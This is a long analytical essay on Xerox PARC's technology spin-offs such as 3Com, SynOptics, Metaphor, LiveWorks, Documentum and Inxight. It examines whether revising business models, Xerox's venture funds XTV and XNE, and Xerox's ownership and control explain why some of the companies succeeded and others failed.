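In Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's account, the founders planned to sell a complete fiber-optic network and hire people to install and service it. Schmidt had also been experimenting with the copper wire in IBM's Token Ring, a competing network, but the founders recognized its importance only after starting the company. They then gave up fiber and sold equipment that ran Ethernet over IBM wiring their customers already had. This saved most of the installation cost and let resellers handle sales and service.

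Derdak's company history *SynOptics Communications, Inc* dates the change earlier. When IBM announced its cabling system in 1984, Schmidt was still at PARC and immediately began adapting Ethernet to it. Ludwick quickly wrote a business plan based on IBM's cables, and the two men used it to persuade Xerox to help them set up a company. On this account, they already had all or a large part of the successful model when they left. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom treat the name SynOptics as a sign of the abandoned fiber-optic plan, but it is weak evidence because the company was originally called Astra Communications, according to Holloway and Morgridge's Stanford business school case *Synoptics* (1998).

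The accounts may be partly compatible, since a founder can write a plan around copper wire and still expect to make most of the money from fiber. But the date matters, because if Ludwick had already described the copper-wire business to Xerox, then Xerox turned down a plan it was able to evaluate.

Holloway and Morgridge report that Ludwick and Schmidt tried to interest both Xerox's divisions and the established Ethernet vendors in running Ethernet over telephone wire, and that all of them declined. The vendors had no copier business, so that can't explain why they declined. Derdak's simpler explanation is that many experts expected radio interference to make ordinary telephone wire unusable, and that even the people at Xerox who approved the spin-off doubted the technology would work.

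It did work, and in 1987 SynOptics introduced a product that ran on telephone wire, which most American offices already had in their walls. By Derdak's figures, revenue rose from $6.1 million that year to $40.1 million in 1988 and $388 million in 1992. The business model deserves part of the credit because it spared customers the expense of new cable. But it would have been useless if Schmidt hadn't solved the interference problem, so it is hard to say that the business model changed while the technology stayed constant.

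### Metaphor

Liddle founded Metaphor in 1982 with Donald Massaro, who had run Xerox's Office Products Division. They had disagreed with Xerox over how to sell the Star, not over whether its technology was good. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Liddle* (2020), Liddle recalls that after a single demonstration, Massaro asked for the Star to be moved into his division and charged his other businesses to cover its cost of $10 million a year. The Star then had salespeople whom he and Massaro could train. Later an executive took control of all of Xerox's sales forces. Liddle says that someone selling $7 billion or $8 billion worth of products would not spend much time on $70 million or $100 million worth. He and Massaro left as a result, though he is not certain that keeping the sales force would have saved the Star.

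Metaphor's product let non-programmers search large company databases. A marketing manager who wanted to compare prices and sales normally had to ask a programmer to write a report. With Metaphor, the manager could build the query by manipulating symbols on a screen. The company sold its own software and workstations together as a complete system, through its own sales force. Warnock told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that "Metaphor took the Xerox business model with them."

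Liddle told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that Metaphor had no choice but to make the entire system, because in 1982 there were no standards to build on and no packaged software for the purpose. He said it also needed knowledgeable salespeople, because nobody could have sold such a product in a shop. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom find this plausible but reply that Adobe started in much the same position. It also lacked standards and an obvious way to distribute its product, and had planned to build everything itself.

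Adobe and Metaphor are less alike than the comparison suggests. Adobe needed a printer manufacturer to add one piece of software to a machine it was already making. Metaphor needed a computer with a good graphical display, a fast network and a connection to the customer's mainframe, and Liddle remembers the early IBM PC as far too weak for that kind of work. His defense is persuasive for 1982 but weaker for later in the decade, since by 1988 IBM itself thought its newer personal computers could run Metaphor's software.

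An expensive sales force also makes it difficult to move to cheaper products later. Liddle's example is a reduced version of the Star, priced at about $10,000, that Xerox introduced after he had left. Customers were willing to pay that, but the price did not cover the cost of a Xerox salesperson. If, to use invented figures, a salesperson costs $200,000 a year and a quarter of the price can be spent on selling, the salesperson has to sell 8 systems a year at $100,000 each, 80 machines at $10,000, or about 840 adapter cards at 3Com's price of $950. Someone who visits large companies in person can sell 8 systems a year but probably not 840 cards. The choice between a direct sales force and resellers largely determines which products a company can afford to offer.

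Metaphor sold its workstations for $4,000 each, and Liddle says they were very profitable, but the company as a whole did poorly. In 1988, Tech Monitor reported that Metaphor had raised $60 million in equity and had about 125 installations, or about $480,000 in equity per installation. The company had filed to go public in October 1987, but the stock market crashed.

IBM then bought a stake for a reported $15 million, which Tech Monitor later put at 10 percent of the company. If both figures are right, IBM valued Metaphor at about $150 million, two and a half times what investors had put in. IBM may have paid extra to secure the technology, but an observer in 1988 could reasonably have called Metaphor's business model a success. In 1991, IBM bought the rest of the company for less than the total investors had put in.

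Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say that Metaphor hardly modified its business model. That is fair for the first six years but not for the last three. Under the 1988 agreement, Metaphor was to adapt its software for IBM's personal computers, and IBM was to market it. Tech Monitor's *IBM hides Metaphor’s Data Interpretation System light under a bushel* describes IBM selling the software under its own name. The two companies then planned another program together, which Metaphor would have been free to sell to other computer makers. This was quite close to Adobe's business model. Metaphor may have changed too late, or selling software through IBM may not have paid it enough. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom do not discuss the change, so we cannot tell which from their comparison.

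### LiveWorks

LiveWorks, formed in 1992, sold an electronic whiteboard. Whatever a person wrote on one board appeared on another in a different office, so distant groups could work together. PARC had used the boards to link its researchers in California with Xerox staff elsewhere, and the first customers were other parts of Xerox.

A Xerox technologist took charge of LiveWorks when it began to expand. The managers identified several technical problems to fix, but they took sales wherever they found them. The boards were expensive to make, and although revenue peaked at about $14 million, LiveWorks never made a profit. It had little success selling the boards through Xerox's sales force and had no outside partners. Mark Myers, Xerox's chief technical officer at the time, recalled that they had expected to work out the business after reaching the market, but "couldn't figure out how to make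 money." LiveWorks looked into licensing the technology to other manufacturers only near the end. It closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom judge that the technology was sound and that LiveWorks failed because it never found a viable business model. They mention that people who saw the whiteboards found them exciting, but this does not show that many companies would have paid enough to cover the cost. Nobody tried licensing early enough to find out whether it would have worked. The history of LiveWorks is consistent with the boards being either a valuable invention that the company sold badly or an appealing one that was too expensive for what it did.

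### Documentum

Xerox's internal venture capital fund, XTV, invited Howard Shao and John Newton to spend six months at PARC looking for technology they could turn into a business. They chose document management software. An earlier Xerox study of its customers, called Express, had found that many large companies struggled to coordinate enormous numbers of documents. A drug company, for example, had to assemble reports on its clinical trials for the Food and Drug Administration.

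PARC already had much of the necessary technology, but its researchers had built it for proprietary computers that customers did not own. Shao and Newton visited customers, studied their document problems and noted which machines and programs they used. They then designed a product that would run on that equipment, which meant discarding all of PARC's document management code and rewriting the program from scratch.

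Documentum, formed in January 1990, sold its software largely through Xerox's sales force, and this worked well. It later added its own sales channels. The company went public in 1996, when Xerox still owned more than 30 percent of it.

Documentum does not fit a simple version of the thesis, that technology fails under Xerox's business model and succeeds under a different one. It sold to the large organizations that Xerox already served, through the same salespeople. The only big difference was that customers no longer had to buy a complete system from one supplier. Its founders found their business model at PARC, before the company existed, when they had Xerox's research on its customers. They may have brought a fresher perspective to PARC's work than its own researchers did.

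### Testing the explanation

| Company | Technology | First business model | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet | Networks for personal computers, sold by its own sales force | Cheap cards for the IBM PC, sold by resellers | Went public in 1984 |
| Adobe | Page description language | Complete publishing systems | Licensed software to printer makers | Became a large public company |
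| SynOptics | Ethernet over new kinds of cable | Complete fiber-optic networks, though accounts differ | Equipment for wiring already installed, sold by resellers | $388 million in revenue in 1992 |
| Metaphor | Graphical database queries | Complete systems, sold by its own sales force | Little before the 1988 agreement with IBM | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboard | Complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Explored licensing near the end | Closed in 1997 |
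| Documentum | Document management | Software for customers' existing equipment, through Xerox's sales force | Added its own sales channels | Went public in 1996 |

In the table, companies seem to have done well when they stopped selling complete systems and badly when they continued. This pattern could partly reflect how Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the companies. They already knew how each one had turned out, and they wanted companies that had created value as well as some that had kept to Xerox's model.

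Suppose, for example, that 20 of the 35 spin-offs had revised their business models and 15 had not, and that one in five companies in each group succeeded. Revision would then have made no difference. A researcher could still choose the four successful companies that had revised their models, add two of the twelve failures that had not, and produce a table much like this one. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom acknowledge that some of the other Xerox spin-offs tried new business models and failed, but they do not say how many, or whether any company succeeded with Xerox's model unchanged. Without this information, nobody can calculate whether changing the model improved a company's chances.

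Chesbrough and Rosenbloom also warn against circular reasoning. In their view, the best measure of a business model is the success of the company that uses it, which would make the claim that good models lead to success true by definition. To avoid this, a researcher would have to describe each model by features observable before the outcome is known, such as whether the company sold through resellers or worked with other firms' equipment. They do report some features of this kind, noting that Metaphor and LiveWorks used no outside partners, while the four successful companies all depended on other companies' products or sales channels.

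But they describe the companies' final models, some of which success had already altered. They list setting the industry standard for Ethernet as part of 3Com's position, and PostScript's becoming the standard for scalable fonts as part of Adobe's. A company cannot simply decide to set a standard, since other manufacturers adopt one partly because it is already winning. Metaphor again fits poorly when it comes to partners, because it had IBM as one from 1988 and still lost money for its investors.

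The comparison also assumes that all six technologies had similar potential. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom judge that Metaphor's and LiveWorks's held as much promise as the others, but they give no independent measure. The companies also started as much as thirteen years apart and sold very different things. 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics all sold products that became more useful as offices bought personal computers, which they did by the millions in the 1980s. LiveWorks had no comparable boom to help it sell whiteboards in 1992. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom could answer that choosing a growing market is part of designing a business model, and in Metcalfe's case they would be right. It is less clear that Schmidt and Ludwick chose their market, since they were responding to an announcement by IBM.

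Success might also have caused the revisions, because a company that survives has more time to revise its plans. Consulting fees and venture capital kept 3Com alive until the IBM PC appeared, and a poorer company with the same ideas might have closed in 1981. This objection does not apply to Metaphor, which had nine years and at least $60 million and so could have tried something else sooner. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest that venture capitalists force companies to change when their business model is not working. 3Com's investors did insist on the hiring that eventually led to its IBM PC products. Metaphor's investors apparently either did not press for a change or could not get one in time.

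Chesbrough and Rosenbloom present their conclusions from the six companies as hypotheses that need further testing. They conjecture that when a technology is new and nobody is sure what customers want, a company that keeps revising its business model has more chances to find a profitable use for the technology, which may contribute to its success. This would be wrong only if companies that searched harder did no better, on average, than those that kept their first idea, so it allows for some revisions that fail and some companies that succeed without revising their plans.

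Documentum and LiveWorks probably offer the closest comparison for testing the conjecture. Xerox supported both, they started within about two years of each other, and both used its sales force to sell to large companies. Before starting the company, Documentum's founders spent six months finding out what customers needed and what equipment they had. LiveWorks's managers expected to settle such questions once their product was on the market. The two companies lack several of the differences that make 3Com and Metaphor hard to compare, and the result favors the conjecture. But this is only one pair, and customers for document software may simply have had a more pressing problem than customers for whiteboards.

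## How Xerox managed the departures of 35 ventures

*Graceful exits and missed opportunities* (Chesbrough, 2002) describes four policies that Xerox adopted one after another to deal with its 35 spin-offs. Chesbrough concludes that Xerox missed a large opportunity because of these policies. He rejects the popular version of the story, in which Xerox lost its best technology through neglect. Many people know Xerox's history from *Fumbling the Future*, a 1988 book by Smith and Alexander about the company's failure to develop the personal computer.

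Chesbrough drew on more material than earlier writers. *Fumbling the Future* and Hiltzik's *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) both end their accounts in 1983, and neither covers spin-offs from Xerox laboratories other than PARC. Xerox opened its first research center in Webster, New York, in 1960 and later added PARC and centers in Canada, England and France. Chesbrough looked for spin-offs from all of them.

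He then interviewed people at Xerox and at the spin-offs, including Metcalfe of 3Com, Ludwick of SynOptics and two heads of PARC, William Spencer and John Seely Brown. Because people forget and tend to flatter themselves, he collected public evidence from the time to help them remember and left out anything a second person could not confirm. These checks do not entirely solve the problem, because a manager who simply let a researcher go in 1979 might well remember it in 1999 as a policy. The risk is smaller for the later years, when Xerox had written rules.

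| Policy | Who decided | Who paid | What Xerox received | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving departures alone | The researchers who left | Customers and outside investors | Very little, such as $1,000 for the Ethernet license | 3Com |
| Case-by-case deals | PARC and corporate managers, one deal at a time | Outside companies and investors, sometimes with Xerox | Shares in some cases, payment for equipment in others | SDL |
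| Xerox Technology Ventures (XTV) | Three fund partners, who needed approval to spend more than $2 million | A $30 million Xerox fund, with outside investors joining later where possible | 80 percent of the fund's gains | Documentum |
| Xerox New Enterprises (XNE) | Boards made up of Xerox managers | Xerox's annual budget | About 80 percent of each company's stock | Inxight |

### From leaving researchers alone to making deals

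At first, Xerox took little part in its researchers' departures. Metcalfe left on his own initiative, found his own customers and investors, and paid only $1,000 to license the Ethernet patents.

Senior managers had a more urgent problem in the copier business. David Kearns, who became chief executive in 1982, later wrote that Xerox's share of copier installations had fallen from 80 percent to 13 percent. He thought that if the company had done nothing, it would have had to hold a fire sale and close by 1990. Managers in that position understandably spent little time on a few departing computer scientists.

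Xerox also made some deliberate trades. It had bought a small stake in Apple for $1 million and wanted a closer relationship with the company, so the Xerox executive in charge of the investment pressed PARC to give Steve Jobs a detailed demonstration of its work. Jobs went on to use many of the Star's ideas in the Lisa and the Macintosh. Xerox partly owned the company that received the demonstration, although writers often tell this story as the plainest case of Xerox giving its technology away. Its stake, which according to Chesbrough was eventually worth $50 million, was far too small to make up for what Apple learned.

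Xerox soon began to negotiate with people who wanted to leave. Komag, which made magnetic disks for computers, and SynOptics both took much of their laboratory equipment and paid Xerox something for it later. This let their engineers keep working without a break.

Xerox became a part owner of SDL, a maker of semiconductor lasers. Donald Scifres, the Xerox researcher behind the company, had developed most of the techniques it used and eventually held 66 patents, 30 of them related to laser diodes. Spectra Physics, an established laser company, invested alongside Xerox. Spencer and Scifres remember the details differently. Scifres recalls that Xerox had to put in an additional $1 million and Spectra Physics an additional $3 million, which gave Spectra Physics the larger share.

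Xerox could also take a company back, as it did with Envos, an artificial intelligence spin-off that returned after nine months. A spokesman quoted in *Industry Briefs* nevertheless said Xerox was "absolutely" committed to developing similar ventures.

These deals support Chesbrough's claim that Xerox did not merely neglect its technology. But 3Com and Adobe, the two spin-offs that came to be worth more than Xerox, both left before Xerox had a formal procedure for departures. Xerox may have had a policy of leaving departures alone, but an outsider would have had trouble distinguishing that from having no policy. In these two cases, the popular story of neglect is close to right about what Xerox did, even if it is unfair about why.

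### Xerox Technology Ventures

Case-by-case negotiation could be slow. In 1988, several senior managers were negotiating terms for ParcPlace, which wanted to sell a programming language developed at PARC in the 1970s. *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) describes these talks as "protracted and painful." *Fumbling the Future* also appeared in 1988. According to Tech Monitor, Kearns took a copy to the office of Robert Adams, a senior executive, and said he did not want this to happen again.

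Gompers and Lerner, who draw much of their account from a Harvard case study by Hunt and Lerner, report that Kearns set up a task force that included Adams. The task force found that Xerox had done well from occasional investments in other firms, such as Apple and the telephone equipment maker Rolm. Two funds from the early 1980s, which were more formal, had done poorly, largely because people inside Xerox disagreed about what to invest in.

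To stop technology from leaving the company, the task force considered either suing employees who took it with them or investing in their new companies. Lawsuits were unpromising because California's courts gave employers little protection against departing employees, and a company known for suing its researchers might have had trouble hiring good ones. Kearns chose to invest and committed $30 million to what became Xerox Technology Ventures. Accounts differ on whether the fund began in 1988 or 1989.

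Robert Adams, who ran the fund, was almost certainly the same man who had opposed making Interpress an open standard when he was head of printing. Tech Monitor places both XTV and Xerox's laser-printer business in El Segundo, California, and Chesbrough draws on interviews with a Robert Adams for both PARC's early years and XTV. Spencer told Chesbrough that the fund was partly a consolation prize for Adams, whom Xerox had passed over for promotion.

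If this was the same man, he may not have changed his mind. Through XTV, he could let a new company use Xerox's technology as it liked while Xerox kept a share of the profit. A large stake in Adobe would have answered much of his objection that Xerox would earn nothing from an open standard.

XTV was legally a division of Xerox, but its partners negotiated terms much like those of an independent venture capital firm:

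- They could spend up to $2 million at a time without permission. Larger sums needed the approval of a board made up of Xerox's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief patent counsel.
- Their only goal was to maximize the return on investment. They hoped to beat both the average venture fund and the minimum return Xerox required of its own projects.
- They received 20 percent of the fund's gains, the usual share for venture capitalists, and Xerox received the other 80 percent.
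- The fund was to last ten years, although Xerox could dissolve it after five under certain conditions.

The partners wanted these rules in writing because earlier corporate venture programs had run into trouble. Gompers and Lerner say that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies tried venture investing in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and that a typical program from the late 1960s lasted only four years. Many programs had tried both to make money and to follow new technology, so their owners were often disappointed by one result or the other. Companies also disliked paying venture managers a share of the profits, which made it hard to hire good ones.

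Each company XTV invested in was a separate legal entity with its own board and officers. Xerox started with about 80 percent of the stock, and the rest went to the engineers and a manager, usually hired from outside. Xerox's lawyers wanted to give employees only bonuses tied to the company's growth. XTV insisted on stock options, as was normal in Silicon Valley, partly because these would help attract other investors. As those investors bought in, XTV expected Xerox's stake to fall to between 20 and 50 percent.

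The companies could also ignore some of Xerox's habits. Xerox normally designed copiers that technicians could service in almost any country, and wrote manuals for them in many languages. An XTV company could instead build a product for a few demanding customers who cared more about performance than manuals. It could sell cheaper products, too. Adams told a reporter that Xerox's salespeople "would scoff at selling a $1,000 item," much the same problem Liddle had seen with the cheaper version of the Star.

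The partners searched Xerox's laboratories for ideas that were too small or unusual for the company, rather than waiting for unhappy employees to come to them. After about three years they had formed 14 companies. Eleven were still operating, eight of them with revenue, while two had closed and Xerox had taken one back. ChannelBind, which made a machine for binding small numbers of pages, had sales of $5 million in 1991, its second year. Xerox's foreign marketing companies helped sell the machine, and ChannelBind showed it on Xerox's stand at trade fairs.

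### What XTV earned and why Xerox closed it

Gompers and Lerner estimate that the $30 million fund produced capital gains of $219 million. Under the 80/20 agreement, about $175 million of this would have gone to Xerox and about $44 million to the three partners. After paying the partners and allowing for the timing of investments and payouts, Xerox earned an annual return of at least 56 percent, compared with an average of 13.7 percent for independent venture funds started in 1989.

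Gompers and Lerner had no record of what Xerox received, so they assumed that it sold its shares in each company that went public at the time of the offering. They call this conservative because share prices rose substantially afterwards. They valued most of the unsold investments at cost less 25 percent. Xerox did keep some shares after the offerings, however. Document Sciences, an XTV company that made software for composing documents, bought back about 19 percent of its stock from Xerox in 2003 for about $2.7 million, according to its press release (Document Sciences 2003). That price valued the whole company at only about $14 million.

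Most of the money also came from very few companies. Xerox owned more than 30 percent of Documentum, which was worth between $323 million and $351 million when it went public. A 30 percent stake was worth roughly $100 million, nearly half of the fund's estimated gains. Venture funds commonly depend on one or two big successes in this way, so the fund's 56 percent return is a poor measure of how the other dozen companies did.

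Chesbrough puts the partners' share higher, at $55 million to $75 million. He treats $219 million as what Xerox kept after paying the partners, and uses $300 million, a figure Adams claimed, as the upper estimate. The total gain would then have been $274 million to $375 million, and one-fifth of that is about the share he gives for the partners. On either calculation, the three partners, who were Xerox employees, stood to earn at least $14 million each.

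These figures don't include a further benefit. Some observers told Gompers and Lerner that Xerox began funding more of its own risky projects because managers feared XTV would otherwise take them and succeed.

Xerox ended XTV in 1996, the year Documentum went public and well before the planned ten years were up. strategy+business' *Putting Ideas to Work* says that the fund was financially successful but did little to move Xerox's own research to market. This complaint is strange, because Kearns had set up the fund for that purpose and its best investment began with PARC's research. The article relied heavily on Andrew Garman, an executive of the organization that replaced XTV, who had reason to prefer the new arrangement. He objected more specifically that venture capitalists arrive late and want a product on the market within six months. A technology that needed several more years of development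 would have been a poor investment for XTV, however important it was to Xerox.

Mawson, the chief executive of the trade publication Global Venturing, says that Xerox closed the fund "reportedly due to politics." Chesbrough finds the decision hard to understand without the hostility to XTV that several people described to him off the record. The hostility probably had several sources. The partners stood to become rich from inventions that other Xerox employees had made. XTV also competed with the rest of the company. About a year after Documentum started, Xerox formed a division called XSoft to sell its own document management software, and XSoft did far worse. Finally, Kearns was no longer in charge, and Gompers and Lerner observe that new managers often close venture programs because they see them as their predecessors' pet projects.

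They also compared corporate and independent venture funds using more than 32,000 investments made between 1983 and 1994. Companies with corporate backers were at least as likely to go public as those backed by independent funds, particularly when their business was close to the corporate parent's. Corporate programs were generally short-lived, but those that invested close to the parent's business were about as stable as independent funds.

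Documentum and Document Sciences were both close to Xerox's main business, and Gompers and Lerner consider XTV's strategic focus important to its success. Their findings imply that XTV should also have lasted, but it did not. Its closeness to Xerox's business may have made the fund harder to tolerate, because a manager who would not have minded XTV making money from medical equipment could hardly ignore its success with documents.

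### Xerox New Enterprises and Inxight

Xerox replaced XTV with Xerox New Enterprises, which Chesbrough describes as triage. Xerox kept companies that fitted its overall strategy and withdrew from areas it considered marginal. For example, Tech Monitor reports that XSoft ceased to exist after Xerox kept its document management products and turned other parts of the division into separate companies, InConcert, Chrystal and Inxight.

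XNE companies belonged to Xerox but operated outside its normal divisions. Xerox provided the initial funding, kept about 80 percent of the stock and reserved the rest for managers, who gave up their Xerox pensions and profit sharing in return. Xerox aimed to decide within three to five years whether to take each company public, close it or bring it back into Xerox. Unlike XTV, XNE did not seek outside investors or plan to give up control.

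This made the managers' shares less attractive than they sounded. An outside investor's offer sets a price for a company, and a public offering lets employees sell their shares. At XNE, somebody had to estimate each company's value once a year, and Chesbrough thought all but one were years away from a public offering.

Accounts differ on how much freedom the companies had. Gompers and Lerner say that XNE's managers had autonomy and pay closer to those of managers in an ordinary corporate division. But the president of dpiX, an XNE company that made flat-panel displays for aircraft and sensors for X-ray machines, told *strategy+business* that he could form alliances without interference from headquarters. He also said that each XNE company would probably need its own business model. Brown, in *Assessing Corporate Research*, thought that corporate research should create new business models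 as well as new technologies. People at Xerox therefore already understood that a new technology may need a new business model, as Chesbrough and Rosenbloom would later conclude.

Inxight is a useful test of how far the lesson helped. Its technology came from Xerox, where researchers had worked on ways of displaying information since the 1970s and their work on language had produced more than 40 patents. One product, the Hyperbolic Tree, kept the pages people had already visited in view at a smaller size, so they could search thousands of linked pages without losing their place. Another recognized "buying" and "bought" as forms of the same word, which helped people search large collections of text.

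Inxight's president, Mohan Trikha, planned to sell these programs as components that other software companies would build into their own products. The plan, which looked much like Adobe's, meant he would not need a large sales force or have to compete with established software firms. Early customers included Oracle and the search company Verity.

GarciaTello, Nordberg and Sonnett, in *Profiting from Innovation*, a set of teaching slides on a Harvard case about the company, reproduce Trikha's forecast. The last row below divides the number of new contracts by the number of employees:

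| | 1996 (actual) | 1997 (estimate) | 1998 (forecast) | 1999 (forecast) | 2000 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ million | 0.8 | 6.2 | 15.9 | 31.1 | 46.8 |
| Profit before tax, $ million | −2.2 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| New contracts | 10 | 35 | 78 | 117 | 173 |
| Employees | 28 | 32 | 55 | 77 | 108 |
| New contracts per employee | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Trikha expected new contracts to grow almost fivefold between 1997 and 2000 and staff to grow a little more than threefold. That would be reasonable if Inxight could write a program once and sell it many times with little extra work. If each employee could handle only as many new contracts as in 1997, Inxight would need about 158 people in 2000 rather than the 108 he expected.

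Inxight met its targets in 1997 but missed them in 1998, because each customer needed the software extensively adapted to its own product. Trikha resigned at the end of that year. A chief executive from outside Xerox took over in February 1999 and turned Inxight into a services business. The software company Business Objects bought Inxight in 2007.

Inxight started with a business model quite unlike the copier's and still had to find another one. Adobe had spread the high cost of PostScript over every printer sold, but Inxight's costs rose with each new customer. This supports Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's view that nobody can work out the right model for a new technology in advance. It also means XNE's managers could not have found the right model just by avoiding the copier's.

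GarciaTello and colleagues compare XNE's handling of Inxight with what a venture capitalist might have done. Xerox paid for Inxight from its annual budget, chose a Xerox manager to run it and filled the board with XNE presidents and other Xerox staff, who met quarterly. A venture capitalist would probably have released the money in stages, hired someone who knew the market and held board meetings every month. Such a board might have noticed sooner how much it cost to adapt the software, but it might also have closed the company in 1998. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough uses statistics on the whole group to examine whether Xerox's control hurt the spin-offs more generally.

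Xerox later returned to venture investing with a fund reportedly worth $250 million. Three members of the fund's team then left to start an independent firm, Myriad Venture Partners. According to VentureBeat, Myriad began with $100 million and Xerox as its main investor.

PARC itself became a separate company in 2002, still owned by Xerox. ABC News' *Xerox's Research Arm Now a Business, Execs Say* later put its research staff at about 165, down from a peak of 280. In 2023 Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. According to Keypoint Intelligence, a printing-industry research firm, Xerox can still use PARC's researchers for less than it would cost to run the laboratory itself.

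## Ownership, management and the size of the loss

Inxight had a Xerox manager as its chief executive and a board full of Xerox staff, and it missed its targets. Documentum, founded by two men from outside PARC with money from XTV, did very well. Chesbrough (2003) compared the ownership, management and financial performance of all 35 spin-offs to find out whether this was a pattern.

He started from a conflict that any parent company faces. A research laboratory's discoveries are unpredictable, so some will suit none of the company's businesses. A spin-off is one way to earn something from them. The spin-off needs freedom to experiment so it can find out what the technology is good for. But if it uses the parent's sales force or factories, the parent will want to coordinate the spin-off's plans with those of its other businesses.

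Chesbrough found that the larger Xerox's initial stake in a spin-off, the worse the spin-off later performed. Spin-offs with a higher percentage of venture capitalists on the board performed better, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive performed worse. He concluded that the harm came from how Xerox managed the companies it owned, not from the shareholding itself. His interviews suggested that these companies looked for uses of their technology close to Xerox's own business, while those that followed outside investors' practices searched more widely.

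### Ownership and control

A parent company can own most of a business and still let outsiders influence how it is run. Thermo Electron, an American manufacturer, kept 80 percent of several subsidiaries and sold the remaining shares on the stock market, so investors valued each subsidiary.

Xerox initially owned about 80 percent of the companies in both XTV and XNE. But XTV's partners usually hired managers from outside and looked for other investors, whereas XNE relied on Xerox's managers and budget. If Xerox's ownership alone had been harmful, XTV's companies should have suffered too, yet the fund earned at least 56 percent a year. This comparison is probably the best support for Chesbrough's interpretation in Xerox's own history. It is limited, though, because nearly half of XTV's estimated gains came from Documentum, and XNE's companies started several years later in different markets.

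Ownership and control are also hard to separate completely. Xerox could fill Inxight's board with its own staff because it owned most of the shares. If large shareholdings lead to Xerox-dominated boards, and those boards lead to poor results, then comparing only companies with similar boards will show no effect of ownership, even though ownership was the original cause. Chesbrough's conclusion is therefore more useful as advice than as a defense of Xerox's shareholdings. A parent can keep its shares if it gives up the power to manage the company and does not take it back. Xerox kept to this arrangement with XTV for about seven years, then closed the fund.

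### What 35 companies can show

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom believe the 35 companies are very nearly all of Xerox's technology spin-offs. The correlations therefore describe what happened at Xerox, with little risk that an unlucky sample distorted them. Because 35 is a small number, predictions based on them are less certain, whether about another company or about Xerox under different rules.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two quantities show no tendency to rise and fall together. With 35 companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.33 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, which means that chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in performance.

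A study like Chesbrough's can detect a large effect but can't measure it precisely. If a study of 35 companies found a correlation of −0.4 between the parent's ownership and later performance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.65 to −0.08, or from a very strong relationship to almost none. A study of this size would also fail, more often than not, to detect a modest effect, such as a true correlation of −0.3.

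Telling the influences apart is even harder, because they tended to occur together. XNE companies usually had a large Xerox shareholding, a Xerox board and no venture capitalists, while 3Com had venture capitalists and was independent of Xerox. If the correlation between Xerox's ownership and having a Xerox insider in charge were 0.8, estimates of their separate effects would be about as imprecise as estimates from 13 companies in which the two were uncorrelated.

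Two very large successes can also dominate an average. Suppose Xerox had owned no shares in 10 of the companies, including 3Com and Adobe, and some shares in the other 25. If 3Com and Adobe had their June 2000 values and every other company was worth $50 million, the companies without Xerox as a shareholder would be worth an average of $3.24 billion, about 65 times the average for the rest. Without 3Com and Adobe, the difference would disappear. Ranking the companies or using logarithms of their values can reduce the problem, but the result would still depend partly on two companies that left before Xerox had a policy on ownership.

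The date of founding matters for a similar reason. Xerox took little or no ownership in the earliest spin-offs but about 80 percent of those it formed through XTV and XNE, so the companies in which it held the largest stakes were often the youngest. At 30 percent growth a year, a company founded in 1980 would be 190 times its original size by 2000, while one founded in 1996 would not have tripled. The older companies had also been selling during the personal computer boom of the 1980s. Adjusting for age requires comparing companies of about the same age that had different owners, and Xerox's changes of policy probably left few such pairs.

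### Strong ventures and weak ones

Even a large and precise correlation between Xerox's ownership share and poor performance would not show whether Xerox made its spin-offs worse or kept larger stakes in those that were already weak. Founders with good prospects could raise money elsewhere and had little reason to give Xerox most of the shares. Metcalfe, for example, had paying customers before he had investors. Founders whom nobody else would finance had to accept Xerox's terms. If this happened often, Xerox would have held its largest stakes in the weakest companies without having harmed them.

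The bias could also run the other way. Under XNE, Xerox tried to keep the technologies that mattered to its strategy and to withdraw from marginal ones. If its managers judged prospects well, the companies in which Xerox held large stakes should have started with an advantage. Their poor performance would then mean that Xerox's control was even more harmful than the correlation suggests. The shareholdings alone don't show which way the bias runs.

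With venture capitalists the direction is easier to guess, since they make their living by picking companies that will succeed. The following invented figures show what would happen if they were fairly good at choosing but gave no useful help at all:

| | Venture capitalists invest | They do not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ventures | 10, of which 8 succeed | 5, of which 4 succeed |
| Weak ventures | 5, of which 1 succeeds | 15, of which 3 succeed |
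| All ventures | 15, of which 9 succeed (60 percent) | 20, of which 7 succeed (35 percent) |

Four out of five strong ventures succeed, compared with one out of five weak ones, regardless of who funds them. The companies the investors funded still do much better overall because the investors chose most of the strong ventures.

Success can also bring venture capitalists onto a board. XTV expected outside investors to buy into its companies as they grew, so a company that did well would have gained venture capitalists as directors, while a struggling one kept its Xerox directors. A researcher can rule this out by counting the directors before anyone knows how the company will do, but selection would still be a problem because, even at the beginning, investors know more about a venture than a statistician can record.

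3Com's investors clearly changed the company as well as choosing it, because the hiring they insisted on led to its products for the IBM PC. But Metaphor spent a great deal of venture capital without finding a profitable business. The two cases show that venture investors can help a company, but not how often they do.

Chesbrough's finding about chief executives depends on who counts as an insider. The founders of Adobe and SynOptics came from Xerox. If an insider is anyone who had worked at Xerox, some of the most successful companies had insiders in charge and are exceptions to the correlation. If the term covers only managers whom Xerox appointed, the finding is hard to distinguish from the general effect of Xerox's control. Companies also change managers. LiveWorks expanded under a Xerox technologist but later employed professional managers from outside, three of whom ended up in a lawsuit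 with Xerox. It still failed, which could mean either that outsiders do not help or that they arrived too late.

Xerox might also have put its own people in charge of ventures it thought needed its sales force or technicians. Those ventures would have had less freedom no matter who ran them. Even if an outsider had run LiveWorks from the start, the company would still have had to find customers for an expensive whiteboard.

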